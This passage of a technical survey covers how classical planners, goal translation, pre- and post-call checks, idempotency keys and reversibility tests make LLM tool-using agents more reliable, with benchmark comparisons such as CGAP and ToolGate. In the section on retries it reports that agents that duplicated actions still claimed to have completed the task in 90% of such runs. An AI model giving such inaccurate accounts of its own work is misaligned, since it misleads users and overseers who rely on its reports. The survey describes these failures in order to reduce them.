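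Many of the errors behind these figures had nothing to do with the request. Two of the domain files had no object types, but the models kept adding them, probably because they had seen typed versions of these domains in training. The scores rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. Even so, the figures are often quoted as evidence that models misread requests. Dantas and colleagues, for example, rely on them when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents.

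### Building the problem through a modelling library

A modelling library can catch these mistakes as the language model makes them. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, Saraiva and Kirste give the model tools for declaring an object, a starting fact, a goal or a quantity to minimize, and for undoing a declaration. The library keeps the current version of the problem and checks every change against the domain, rejecting, for example, a fact about an object that hasn't been declared. The model has to compare the finished problem with the user's description once more before the planner runs.

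With the library, the open model Qwen 3.5 produced all but 6 of 2,550 problems from three standard domains exactly right, and GPT-OSS all but 15. Both models were right at least 98% of the time in every domain. When they wrote PDDL directly, they got about 180 and 141 problems wrong, so they were still right about 93% and 94% of the time. Most of the improvement since Planetarium must therefore come from something other than the library, such as better models or easier descriptions.

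Building the problem in small steps may not matter much. GPT-OSS often declared a whole problem in a single call, and 99.5% of the runs that did this at least once were exact. Saraiva and Kirste attribute the gain mainly to the library's checks, which rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls. The final comparison with the description helped less, correcting a wrong problem in only 2.7% of runs.

The task was easier than interpreting a customer's message. The models received the domain and a description, generated by a program from templates, that stated the full starting situation and the goal. They had to write down the objects, starting facts, goals and quantities to minimize, but never had to guess what someone meant. Saraiva and Kirste acknowledge that they didn't test real users' language, ambiguity or missing information.

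In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) tested six models on goals closer to real requests, written informally by video game testers. Each model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some failures came from ambiguous wording and others from things the domain file couldn't express. At 96% accuracy, a shop with 1,000 requests a day would still plan for the wrong goal about 40 times a day.

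### Naming only the requested results

The parser in Shrestha and colleagues' agent, CGAP, writes even less than Intuit's model. It names one tool for each result the user wants, with a short description of the requirement, such as "forecast for Nice on Tuesday", and lists the values the user supplied. It must not add preparatory steps or work out what date "Tuesday" is, because the planner and the tools do that later.

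| System | What the language model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a full description and a worked example | objects, starting state and goal |
| Saraiva and Kirste | a full description and the domain | objects, starting state and goal, through a library |
| Agarwal and colleagues | a user's message and nine kinds of request | the matching kinds and their values |
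| Shrestha and colleagues | a user's messages and the tool catalog | the tools for the requested results, and supplied values |

CGAP's parser has to cite the exact characters in the user's messages that it relies on for each result and value. Ordinary code checks that the cited text exists and that each value can be read from it, so the model can't invent an order number. The model can still misunderstand the text it cites, and Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. If the parser's output has an invalid structure, the model gets one chance to correct it before the turn ends.

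The parser also handles changes to a request. Suppose the user who asked for three forecasts now writes "Use Wednesday instead of Tuesday". The parser cancels the Tuesday forecast and adds one for Wednesday. The Monday results and the coordinates of Nice are still valid, so the agent needs only two more calls. CGAP reuses a finished result only if the parser repeats its description exactly. Otherwise, CGAP treats it as a new request and makes the call again. This does little harm for a forecast, but it could charge a customer twice if the call makes a payment.

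CGAP's goals also differ slightly in meaning from ordinary PDDL goals. If Ana wants a voucher on her order and it already has one, the ordinary PDDL goal `(voucher-applied order1)` is true at the start, so the planner returns an empty plan. In CGAP, a request is complete only after a new call to the tool, so CGAP would try to apply the voucher again.

CGAP's parser records instructions such as "don't spend more than 50 euros" separately and doesn't pass them to the planner. The language models that choose arguments and check results have to follow them.

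### Missing, contradictory and unsupported requests

A planner can include a step that asks the user for a missing date only if the goal is clear. If Ana writes "there's a problem with my order", the agent has to find out what she wants before it plans anything. If she has two pending orders and doesn't say which one she means, the agent should also ask, because both give feasible plans. Ordinary code can catch that case by counting the matching orders.

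The agent should take only some of the starting facts from the user's message. Ana's email address can come from it, but "my order hasn't gone out yet" is only her belief, and the agent should look up the order's status. Permissions must never come from the message, or anyone could get a refund by claiming to be a manager. A developer can enforce this by listing the facts that the model may write and having ordinary code fill in the rest from the shop's records.

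It is best to catch contradictions before the search. Suppose Ana wants her order sent today but also kept pending so that she can add to it. The goal contains both `dispatched` and `pending`, and a complete search correctly finds no plan, but Ana can't tell from that result what is wrong with her request. A rule like Intuit's date check can detect the conflict and return a message that an order can't be both.

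Agarwal and colleagues expect the planner to return no plan for requests outside the catalog. That works only if the model doesn't force them into one of the nine supported kinds, and their test has no category for such requests. Even if the model correctly finds no supported goal, the planner can return an empty plan, because every state satisfies an empty goal. The agent mustn't report that plan as a success. CGAP's parser avoids the problem by listing unsupported requests separately, and the agent mentions them in its reply.

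The reply may come too late if only part of the request is unsupported. Suppose Ana wants her order gift-wrapped and sent, but the shop has no tool for gift-wrapping. CGAP would plan the supported part. Unless the model carrying out the plan stopped to ask, Ana would learn that her order couldn't be gift-wrapped only after the parcel had left. An agent should report unsupported parts before it makes any call that it can't undo.

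Before such a call, the agent can also show the user the goal. Ordinary code should write this message from the problem file, for example "I will send order 4711. I will not apply a voucher." If the language model writes it from the conversation, it may mention a voucher that isn't in the goal. The message should list common options that the goal leaves out, because people easily overlook omissions. Users would soon tire of confirming every request, so the agent can skip this step when the plan only reads data.

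## Carrying out the plan and recovering from failed calls

A feasible plan for the right goal can still fail during execution, because real services time out, return nothing, and serve other users at the same time. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolGate* that about 6% of tool calls on one benchmark came back empty, often with a success status code.

In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent that had no planner. In 44% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that assumed something false about its environment, such as that a missing file existed. Recovering took a median of three extra steps, and in 30% of the cases they traced, the agent never successfully repeated the call.

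### The basic loop

An agent with a planner can supervise its own calls with a short program:

```
state = starting state
plan  = planner(state, goal)
repeat, up to a step limit:
    if state contains goal: report success and stop
    if there is no plan: report the problem and stop
    a = first action in plan
    if a's preconditions don't hold in state:
        plan = planner(state, goal); start the next round
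    arguments = values for a from the request and earlier responses
    response  = call(a, arguments)
    state     = update(state, a, response)
    if response confirms a's add effects: remove a from plan
    else: plan = planner(state, goal)
```

Updating the state is the difficult step. If the call succeeds, the program applies the action's delete effects and adds only the facts that the response confirms. A rejected call suggests that the recorded state is wrong, so the agent should look up the facts that the call required.

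After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the call ran. A safe record is the old state minus the action's delete effects, with nothing added:

state after a timeout = s \ del(a)

Every fact in this state is true whether or not the call ran. By the lemma on conservative specifications, a plan from this state works in both cases, as long as the request doesn't take effect later. If `dispatch_order` times out, the record loses *pending* and doesn't gain *dispatched*. The planner then can't schedule a second dispatch, so the agent has to look up the order's status first.

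This rule doesn't prevent every repeated call. `apply_voucher` has no delete effects, so after a timeout the planner can schedule it again, and Ana may get the discount twice.

### Which changes matter to the rest of the plan

The basic loop checks only the next action's preconditions, so it can miss a problem further ahead. It can also repeat work that somebody else has already done. To avoid both, the program can calculate which facts each remaining part of the plan needs. It starts from the goal and works backward:

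Rₙ = G

Rᵢ₋₁ = pre(aᵢ) ∪ (Rᵢ \ add(aᵢ))

Rᵢ is the set of facts that must hold after call i for the remaining calls to succeed and reach the goal. This backward calculation is called *regression*. For the shop's plan it gives:

| Remaining calls | Facts they need |
|---|---|
| find, apply, dispatch | email, pending |
| apply, dispatch | number, pending |
| dispatch | number, pending, voucher |
| none | voucher, dispatched |

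After each change, the agent can continue from the lowest row whose facts all hold. If a colleague has already applied the voucher, the agent goes straight to the dispatch. It needs a new plan only if no row fits.

*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) extends this method to planning models with rules that derive some facts from others. When Little and Muise changed the state unexpectedly while a plan was running, the agent recovered more than half the time in several of their test domains.

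The agent can react only to changes it knows about, and detecting them may require extra lookups. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) points out that checking a precondition can use more resources than it saves, so an agent should weigh the resources needed against the probability that the fact has changed and the benefit of knowing. In the shop, a status lookup before a dispatch is worth a fraction of a second, but a second lookup of the customer's email address probably isn't.

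Some checks take almost no time. Shan and colleagues built a detector that extracts the assumptions in a coding agent's proposed command and tests them against the actual files and packages. The median check takes 1.5 milliseconds, and 94% of the detector's warnings were right. On 79 tasks, the detector cut the agent's running time by about 16%, but the agent didn't solve more tasks.

### An order that ships between planning and calling

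Suppose Ana wants a voucher applied and her order dispatched. The order is pending, so the planner returns "find, apply, dispatch". The agent calls `find_order` and receives the number 4711. At that moment, a warehouse worker dispatches the order.

The agent's record is still {email, number, pending}, so `apply_voucher` passes the precondition check, but the shop refuses the call. If the agent replans from the same record, the planner returns "apply, dispatch", the shop refuses again, and the agent can repeat this until it reaches the step limit.

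The agent therefore has to correct the recorded state before it replans. A status lookup shows that the order has been dispatched, so the state becomes {email, number, dispatched}. No row of the regression table matches this state, and the planner finds that no plan exists, as is the case for any voucher on a dispatched order. The agent can then tell Ana that her order was dispatched before the agent could apply the voucher, and refer the refund question to the shop's staff.

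If Ana had asked only for a dispatch, the same lookup would have shown that the goal already held. Without making another call, the agent could have reported that the order was on its way.

Checking the status immediately before `apply_voucher` would make this failure rarer, but the order could still ship between the check and the call. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this gap for 16 infrastructure operations on a database. When another program changed the data during the gap, 45.5% of trials with a separate check beforehand ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check.

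The reliable solution is for the tool to test the condition as part of the write. Zheng and colleagues compared two such tests. A *version check* rejects the write if the record has changed at all since the agent read it, while a *condition check* rejects it only if a required fact is now false. Both prevented every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered. When the change was harmless, the version check blocked 80% of the writes and the condition check blocked none. In the shop, a version check would refuse Ana's voucher if somebody had added a delivery note to the order.

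The condition check depends on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards outside the declared conditions, and the check detected none of them. A developer can reuse the domain file's preconditions for these checks, but any precondition missing from the file will also be missing from the check.

### CGAP's checks before and after each call

The agent that Shrestha and colleagues built, CGAP, has a more elaborate version of the basic loop. A language model makes the decisions that need an understanding of the request, and ordinary code checks them:

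1. The model chooses to make the first call in the plan, insert supporting calls, or stop. It can stop to ask the user a question or to report work that it can't do.
2. To make a call, the model cites a source for each argument, which must be a passage in the user's messages or a field in a successful response. It never writes the value itself. Code copies the cited text, converts its type, or applies a function that the developer supplied, such as a date converter. The developer can also configure default values.
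3. Code checks the action's preconditions, the schema, the sources and the application's authorization rules, then makes the call.
4. If the model wants supporting calls, such as the second city lookup in the weather example, it can insert up to four at a time. Each must help to supply something that a requested result needs, and none may itself deliver a requested result. Code checks that the new calls followed by the rest of the plan are still feasible.
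5. After a successful call for a requested result, code checks the record of the call, and a language model compares it with the request. The model answers "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". Only "supported" marks the result as complete.
6. Code updates the state. A successful call can add only facts that the tool's entry declares, and it always applies the declared delete effects. A failed call can remove facts but can't add any.

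The planner runs again if a call fails, lacks a required output or doesn't pass the check in step 5, or if the remaining plan has become infeasible. The model can make at most 32 decisions per user turn. Code also blocks an exact repeat of an unsuccessful call until its sources or the recorded facts about the world change. This prevents pointless loops, but it could block a sensible retry after a short outage.

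Shrestha and colleagues prove two main propositions about these rules. The first covers every call the agent makes:

- The action's preconditions hold in the agent's recorded state.
- Every argument comes from a permitted source or a configured default.
- Every result marked as complete has its own successful call that passed verification.

None of this proves the call was right. The recorded state can be out of date, as it was when Ana's order shipped early. An argument can come from a genuine response about the wrong order, and the model that verifies the result can make a mistake. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's final message to the user, which could describe the results incorrectly.

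The second proposition is that any run that completes the request corresponds to a feasible plan in the planner's model, whatever the language model proposed along the way. So if CGAP answers "no plan", no run that the rules permit can complete the request.

The proof resembles the one for permissive specifications. Step 6 ensures that a call never adds more facts, or deletes fewer, than its action in the planning model. The recorded state is therefore always contained in the state the planning model predicts for the same successful calls, so any call that passes the check during the run is also possible in the planning model. Even if a plan exists, the run can fail because a service is down or the language model cites the wrong source.

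The biggest weakness for tools that change something is that step 5 checks the result only after the call has run. Suppose Ana has two pending orders and the model cites the number of the wrong one. The number comes from a real response and the order is pending, so the call passes every earlier check and the parcel is sent. The verifying model then notices the mistake and doesn't mark the result as complete, so the planner schedules another dispatch and Ana receives two parcels.

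Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't undo a wrong side effect, and they recommend asking for confirmation before consequential calls where appropriate. A developer could also run part of the check before the call. For example, checking whether order 4711 is the one Ana meant requires the request and the argument, which are both available by then.

### Checking contracts without a planner

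ToolGate, which Liu, Peng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, also checks each call before and after it runs, but it has no planner. Each tool has a contract with a precondition on the recorded state and a postcondition on the response. When the language model outputs a tool request, a search program finds up to ten candidates and ranks them. ToolGate then calls the highest-ranked candidate whose precondition holds.

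If the response satisfies the postcondition, ToolGate adds it to the state. Otherwise it discards the response and tries another candidate. In one example, a weather service returns a temperature but not the humidity that the contract requires. ToolGate rejects the response and gets the weather from a second service.

Liu, Peng and colleagues tested ToolGate with four language models. These are the average success rates in percent on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. ToolChain*, the strongest competing method, searches through possible call sequences.

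| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 25.6 | 36.0 |
| ToolChain* | 34.2 | 51.5 |
| ToolGate without contracts | 27.2 | 37.6 |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 34.5 | 52.5 |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 30.9 | 46.2 |
| ToolGate | 38.0 | 57.0 |

ToolGate's postcondition check, which tests each response, helped more than its precondition check, although the precondition check rejected more calls. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. The most common reason for rejection was an invented value, such as a file ID that didn't exist. The precondition check mostly prevented wasted calls, while the postcondition check kept the agent from relying on an empty or wrong response.

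ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is less certain than its lead over ReAct. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate solved 15 of 33 repository tasks and 36 of 40 financial tasks, while ToolChain* solved 13 and 34. Liu, Peng and colleagues describe their test environment as largely static, so the results provide little evidence about how ToolGate handles rate limits or data that changes during a task.

Contracts without a planner can't prevent the agent from making calls in the wrong sequence. In the shop, the precondition of `dispatch_order` holds as soon as the agent has the order number, so ToolGate would let the agent find the order and dispatch it before applying the voucher. ToolGate would then correctly block `apply_voucher`, and Ana would not get her discount.

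Trying another candidate after a bad response is also risky when the tools change something. If a hotel booking succeeds but the response lacks a confirmation number, discarding the response doesn't cancel the booking, and the next candidate may book a second room.

### When a language model agent carries out each step

In the systems described so far, each planned action corresponds to a tool. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (2026), Daneshi, Patra and colleagues from Colorado State University and J.P. Morgan instead give each action to a language model agent. Their demonstration books a conference trip. Fast Downward plans which flights, hotels and taxis to book, and a booking agent searches the available offers for each one.

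The booking agent has information missing from the PDDL files, such as the budget. It also receives the links between its task and the rest of the plan, so it can choose a flight that fits the later bookings. If the planned hotel is too expensive, it can book a cheaper one. The developer therefore doesn't have to describe every offer in PDDL, but the agent may depart from the plan.

Daneshi and colleagues distinguish failures by what the agent booked:

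| Failure | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Type I: nothing booked | the agent invents a booking or exceeds its limit on reasoning | try again |
| Type II: contradiction | the agent books a different hotel from the planned one | keep the booking and replan the rest |
| Type II: conflicting times | the taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m., but check-in is at 3 p.m. | remove the last booking, keep the others and replan |

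A monitoring program checks the bookings after each step. Before replanning, a second language model agent updates the problem file with the existing bookings. Daneshi and colleagues chose a language model for this update because it can adapt to differently written PDDL files. If the domain file is fixed, ordinary code that applies the effects of each confirmed booking seems safer, since a mistake in the update gives the planner a wrong starting state.

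The system can't recover if every remaining offer exceeds the budget, for example when the flight leaves too little money for any hotel. The planner's model doesn't include the budget, so the planner can't detect this problem in advance. Daneshi and colleagues suggest undoing earlier bookings one by one and replanning with the new limits, but they haven't implemented this. Undoing a booking with a real airline would work only if the ticket was refundable.

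Daneshi and colleagues report no measured evaluation. Their demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not how often the bookings fail or the recovery methods succeed. They say the demonstration doesn't begin to address the main challenges they describe.

### Retries that repeat an action

Retrying after a Type I failure is safe only if the first call had no effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as payments, email and software deployment. Some requests succeeded but timed out because the response was lost. After these timeouts, the six strongest models almost always checked what had happened, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases.

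The same models repeated the action in 56% of cases where the first request took effect after the timeout. They checked for its effect, found none and sent the request again, and then both requests went through. In 90% of all runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Li proves that lookups can't solve this problem. Suppose a request times out because it was either lost or delayed. Until a delayed request arrives, every lookup returns the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task must eventually resend a lost request. If the delay is longer than the agent waits, it will also resend the delayed request, and the action will happen twice.

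Waiting helps if the service documents a maximum delay. Waiting two minutes before the lookup gave the right result in 99% of runs with delays of 90 seconds, but waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs with delays of up to two hours.

An *idempotency key*, a label that the agent sends with a request, works better. A service that supports such keys carries out only one request with each key. When Li added key support to every tool that needed it, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

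Ordinary code should supply the key, because models sometimes use the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the irrelevant key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models always chose correctly.

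*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. When an agent replans, the same action may appear at a different position in the new plan. If the key includes the position, the retry gets a new key and loses the protection. A key based on Ana's request, the tool and the order number would stay the same after replanning.

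### Calls that can't be undone

A planner can help identify calls that need extra care. In classical planning, as *POLAR* (2026) notes, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the earlier state. A developer can test this by having the planner search for a plan from the state after the call to the state before it. `set_hold_on` is reversible because `set_hold_off` restores *pending*. `dispatch_order` isn't, because no tool in the shop restores *pending* after an order is dispatched.

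The test covers only the facts in the domain file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for really restoring an earlier state: the agent has a full record of it, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Cancelling a hold may restore the order without changing the customer's belief that the parcel will be late. Restoring a saved file can also erase changes that a colleague made after the agent's edit.

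Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, for effects such as messages to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 were in R4. These labels are drafts, and Sufi's own AI-assisted review agreed with only 75 of 148. Where it disagreed, it mostly rated the tools as harder to undo than the draft labels did. Developers should therefore check the labels for the tools that matter most.

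*POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a system that creates a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. For a trip where the flight was booked before the hotel, this might mean cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still owe a cancellation fee, and a customer who gets a refund for a double charge has been without the money for a few days.

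Irreversible calls are best left until the end, as in the earlier example of cancelling a flight. Suppose Ana wants two orders dispatched only if both can go today. The plan "find the first, dispatch it, find the second, dispatch it" is feasible but risky, because the second lookup may fail after the first parcel has left. Ordinary code can move each irreversible call as late as possible and keep the new order if the validator accepts it, which here puts both lookups before either dispatch. The second dispatch may still fail after the first has succeeded, so a strict "both or neither" guarantee needs a single tool that sends both.

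The agent can also ask for approval before an irreversible call, but this may not reduce interruptions much. Waghmare and Sufi applied two approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. One rule distinguished only between reading and writing, and the other used their classes and tracked what the agent had read. Either rule would have required about 1.6 approvals per run.

The agent should ask the user before continuing if replanning changes what they will get, for example if the planned hotel is full and the replacement costs 40 euros more. It needn't ask if the new plan only uses a different lookup to find the same order.

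Some questions should go to the service's operator instead of the user. After a timeout, Ana can't know whether the shop's servers are still processing her payment, but the shop's staff may be able to find out. In Li's tests, when a service offered no way to look up past actions and a request had taken effect despite an error or timeout, the strongest models asked a simulated operator in 87% of cases and repeated the action in 13%. With services that allowed lookups but had no idempotency keys, they usually relied on the lookup and repeated the action in about 30% of cases.

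## How much a planner improves tool use

Writing specifications, translating requests into goals and checking every call take a lot of work, and an ordinary agent might have made the right calls without it. The most detailed evidence of how much this work helps comes from Shrestha and colleagues, who compared their agent, CGAP, with ordinary tool calling on four benchmarks.

### CGAP against a plain agent

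The benchmarks test different kinds of tool use:

- ToolSandbox simulates a phone assistant, some of whose tools work only when a device setting is on. The test used 120 conversations, and the score measures how closely each run matches a list of expected milestones.
- ComplexFuncBench has requests that need several calls to travel APIs. The test used 250 of them, and the agent succeeds if its calls match a reference solution.
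- BFCL multi-turn, part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, checks the calls and the final state after a conversation. The test used 200 conversations. In some of them a needed function or value is missing, and others contain long distracting text.
- τ²-bench retail has 114 tasks in which a simulated customer wants to cancel, change, return or exchange orders. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up as it should.

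The baseline was a plain agent that receives the same tool catalog and calls tools in a loop until it replies. Shrestha and colleagues ran every task three times with each of three language models (GPT-5 mini and two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B). A task counts as solved if at least two of the three runs solve it, except on ToolSandbox, where the figure is the average score.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain agent (%) | CGAP (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
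|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | ToolSandbox | 52.3 | 81.2 | 28.9 (24.5 to 33.4) |
| | ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 | 58.0 | 10.4 (4.8 to 16.0) |
| | BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 (10.0 to 26.0) |
| | τ²-bench retail | 47.4 | 61.4 | 14.0 (5.3 to 22.8) |
| Qwen3-32B | ToolSandbox | 58.6 | 83.1 | 24.5 (20.2 to 28.8) |
| | ComplexFuncBench | 53.2 | 64.0 | 10.8 (5.2 to 16.4) |
| | BFCL multi-turn | 48.0 | 62.0 | 14.0 (7.0 to 21.0) |
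| | τ²-bench retail | 33.3 | 44.7 | 11.4 (3.5 to 20.2) |
| GPT-5 mini | ToolSandbox | 72.4 | 86.3 | 13.9 (10.2 to 17.5) |
| | ComplexFuncBench | 60.8 | 66.0 | 5.2 (1.6 to 9.2) |
| | BFCL multi-turn | 56.5 | 62.5 | 6.0 (1.5 to 11.0) |
| | τ²-bench retail | 64.9 | 73.7 | 8.8 (0.9 to 16.7) |

CGAP did better in every row, and no interval includes zero. The gains with GPT-5 mini were between a third and two thirds of those with gpt-oss-20b.

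A developer who uses gpt-oss-20b could switch to GPT-5 mini instead of adding CGAP. On three of the four benchmarks, switching would have helped slightly more. The exception is ToolSandbox, where gpt-oss-20b with CGAP scored 81.2 and GPT-5 mini without it scored 72.4.

Part of the ToolSandbox gain depends on the hand-written device rules. In the scenarios that need those rules, CGAP raised the score of gpt-oss-20b from 62.8 to 98.4. But it also raised the score from 34.2 to 63.6 in scenarios where the agent should notice that the needed tool is missing.

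If planning caused most of the improvement, the gain should be larger on longer tasks. The retail results are unclear. With gpt-oss-20b, the gain was 14.1 points on the 64 tasks that involve two or more orders and 14.0 on the other 50. With Qwen3-32B, the gains were 15.6 and 6.0 points, but the intervals are wide and overlap.

### How much of the gain comes from the planner

CGAP's cited sources and its checks before and after each call could raise the scores even without a planner.

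CGAP also uses more tokens, so Shrestha and colleagues gave the plain agent a similar number for checking its own work. This raised its results by only 3 to 5 points with gpt-oss-20b. They also adapted the plan-first agents ReWOO and LLMCompiler. ReWOO did about as well as the plain agent, but LLMCompiler did clearly worse on every benchmark except ToolSandbox, often because the model's output was invalid or its arguments were wrong.

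The most informative test used the version of CGAP in which a language model, instead of the search, writes the plan. The model had one chance to repair an invalid plan. The table shows how many points better CGAP did with search than with model-written plans:

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 16.8 (13.2 to 20.5) | 11.8 (8.5 to 15.2) | 4.8 (2.1 to 7.4) |
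| ComplexFuncBench, success | 4.4 (0.8 to 8.0) | 5.6 (1.6 to 9.6) | 3.2 (0.0 to 6.4) |
| ComplexFuncBench, correct calls | 4.5 (2.2 to 6.9) | 5.3 (3.0 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−1.8 to 1.7) |
| BFCL multi-turn | 10.0 (4.0 to 16.0) | 7.0 (2.0 to 12.0) | 2.0 (−0.5 to 5.0) |
| τ²-bench retail | 7.9 (0.9 to 14.9) | 5.3 (0.9 to 10.5) | 3.5 (−2.6 to 9.6) |

With the two open models, search accounts for roughly half of CGAP's advantage over the plain agent. With GPT-5 mini, search's contribution is clear only on ToolSandbox.

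Some of the difference arises because the model gets only one attempt to repair an invalid plan. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of turns ended because the repaired plan was still invalid, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. A developer could allow more attempts. But CGAP with search was still 9.8 points ahead on tasks where the model never produced an invalid plan. Valid plans can still include unnecessary calls or change a setting at a bad time.

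### When a dependency graph is enough

Shrestha and colleagues also replaced the search with a much simpler program. It starts from the requested results, works backward to the tools that supply their inputs, and puts each tool after the ones it depends on. It ignores delete effects.

With gpt-oss-20b, this simple planner scored within about 3 points of full search on every benchmark, and half a point higher on BFCL. None of the differences was clearly above zero. Small differences are expected because three of the four benchmarks had no delete effects in their planning models, so any order works there as long as each call has its inputs before it runs.

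The exception was the group of ToolSandbox scenarios that depend on device settings. There, gpt-oss-20b was tested with six versions of the agent:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 62.8 |
| Plain agent with extra self-checks | 68.9 |
| CGAP with a model-written plan | 70.7 |
| Plain agent with the rules in its prompt | 79.6 |
| CGAP with the dependency graph | 89.5 |
| CGAP with search | 98.4 |

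The fourth row matters most to a developer deciding whether to build a planner. Shrestha and colleagues rewrote the hand-written rules as five sentences, such as "Looking up holidays requires Wi-Fi", and added them to the prompt. This closed almost half the gap between the plain agent and CGAP, and used only about 5% more tokens. The remaining 18.8 points (12.0 to 25.7) come from CGAP's planning and checks, since both agents had the same rules. A stronger model might follow the five sentences more reliably, but this test used only gpt-oss-20b.

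The last two rows differ only in delete effects, which added 8.9 points (3.6 to 14.5). That figure comes from one model in one simulated phone, so it is weak evidence of how much delete effects would matter in a shop.

The other parts of CGAP also contributed. With gpt-oss-20b, removing the cited sources lowered scores on the four benchmarks by 3.6 to 5.4 points, and removing result verification lowered them by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

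### What CGAP costs to run and set up

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent. On ToolSandbox, it averaged 97,600 tokens per task, compared with 61,700 for the plain agent. The search itself uses no tokens, and the version with model-written plans used about as many tokens as CGAP or slightly more. The extra tokens go mainly to interpreting the request, choosing sources and verifying results. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how much longer users would have to wait.

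The preparation was light compared with the specifications in earlier estimates. BFCL and τ²-bench needed nothing beyond what the tools already provided. ComplexFuncBench needed functions for converting dates and times, and links between tools, which a program extracted from parameter descriptions. ToolSandbox needed the device rules and hand-written names for some outputs.

However, the lighter preparation also weakens the guarantee. The planner had no business rules on τ²-bench and still improved results, so a planner can help without full specifications. Those gains don't show how much full specifications would add.

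### Shortening the tool menu

A planner can also help an agent by hiding tools. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026), by the researchers behind Contract2Tool, does this with a filter that reads the same kind of contract. Before each step, a breadth-first search finds the shortest sequence of tools from the current state to the goal. The filter shows the language model only the first tool in that sequence, and the model fills in the arguments.

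They compared six ways of choosing which tools to show, using 100 simulated tools, 102 calendar, email and file tasks, and four language models:

| Tools shown at each step | Success | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 0.61 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 0.72 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 0.65 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
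| Every tool in the shortest sequence | 0.99 | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| The next tool in the shortest sequence | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Showing the agent fewer tools helped only when the right ones remained. Keyword matching can drop a tool that the task needs. Filtering by preconditions alone did worse than showing the whole catalog, because it keeps tools that would run but don't bring the agent closer to the goal.

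The success rate of 0.99 mainly confirms that the contracts fit the tasks. When only one tool is visible, the search chooses the tool, not the model. The benchmark also supplies the starting state and goal of every task as facts, and its tools never fail.

As with CGAP, weaker models gained most. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0.48 to 0.94. Claude Sonnet 4 already solved every task with all 100 tools, but the filter cut its tokens from 24,858 to 1,819 per task. For a strong model, using fewer tokens may be the better reason to filter.

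There is evidence that stronger models can also lose accuracy when a catalog contains irrelevant tools. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5's score for writing a whole plan fell from 77.3 to 55.4 when the catalog included extra tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 79.3 to 67.0. Both models lost less when they chose one step at a time.

The filter would be risky in the three-tool shop. The shop's contracts have no delete effects, so after `find_order` the filter ranks applying the voucher and dispatching the order as equally good next steps. If it shows only `dispatch_order`, the model can't apply the voucher first, even if it would have done so as a plain agent with all three tools.

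### Plans that somebody else wrote

Another way to isolate the value of a plan is to give the agent a good one as text. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, did this for retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each task had a plan written in advance, with subgoals and the dependencies between them. In the control condition, the agent instead received an equal number of shuffled words from the shop's policy.

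Across 265 matched pairs of runs with four models, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. This difference is consistent with the order of calls mattering more as their number grows, but it comes from a single split of 23 tasks.

The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek v4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, Doubao Pro gained 4, and Kimi lost 1. Dropping either of the first two makes the interval for the average include zero. When the models wrote their own plans, only Qwen Turbo did at least as well as with the prewritten ones.

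A person wrote these plans, and Zhang and colleagues have no record of what information that person had. If the person had looked at the solutions, the plans might contain details that no planner could know beforehand. The result is therefore a rough guide to what a planner's output would achieve if used instead.

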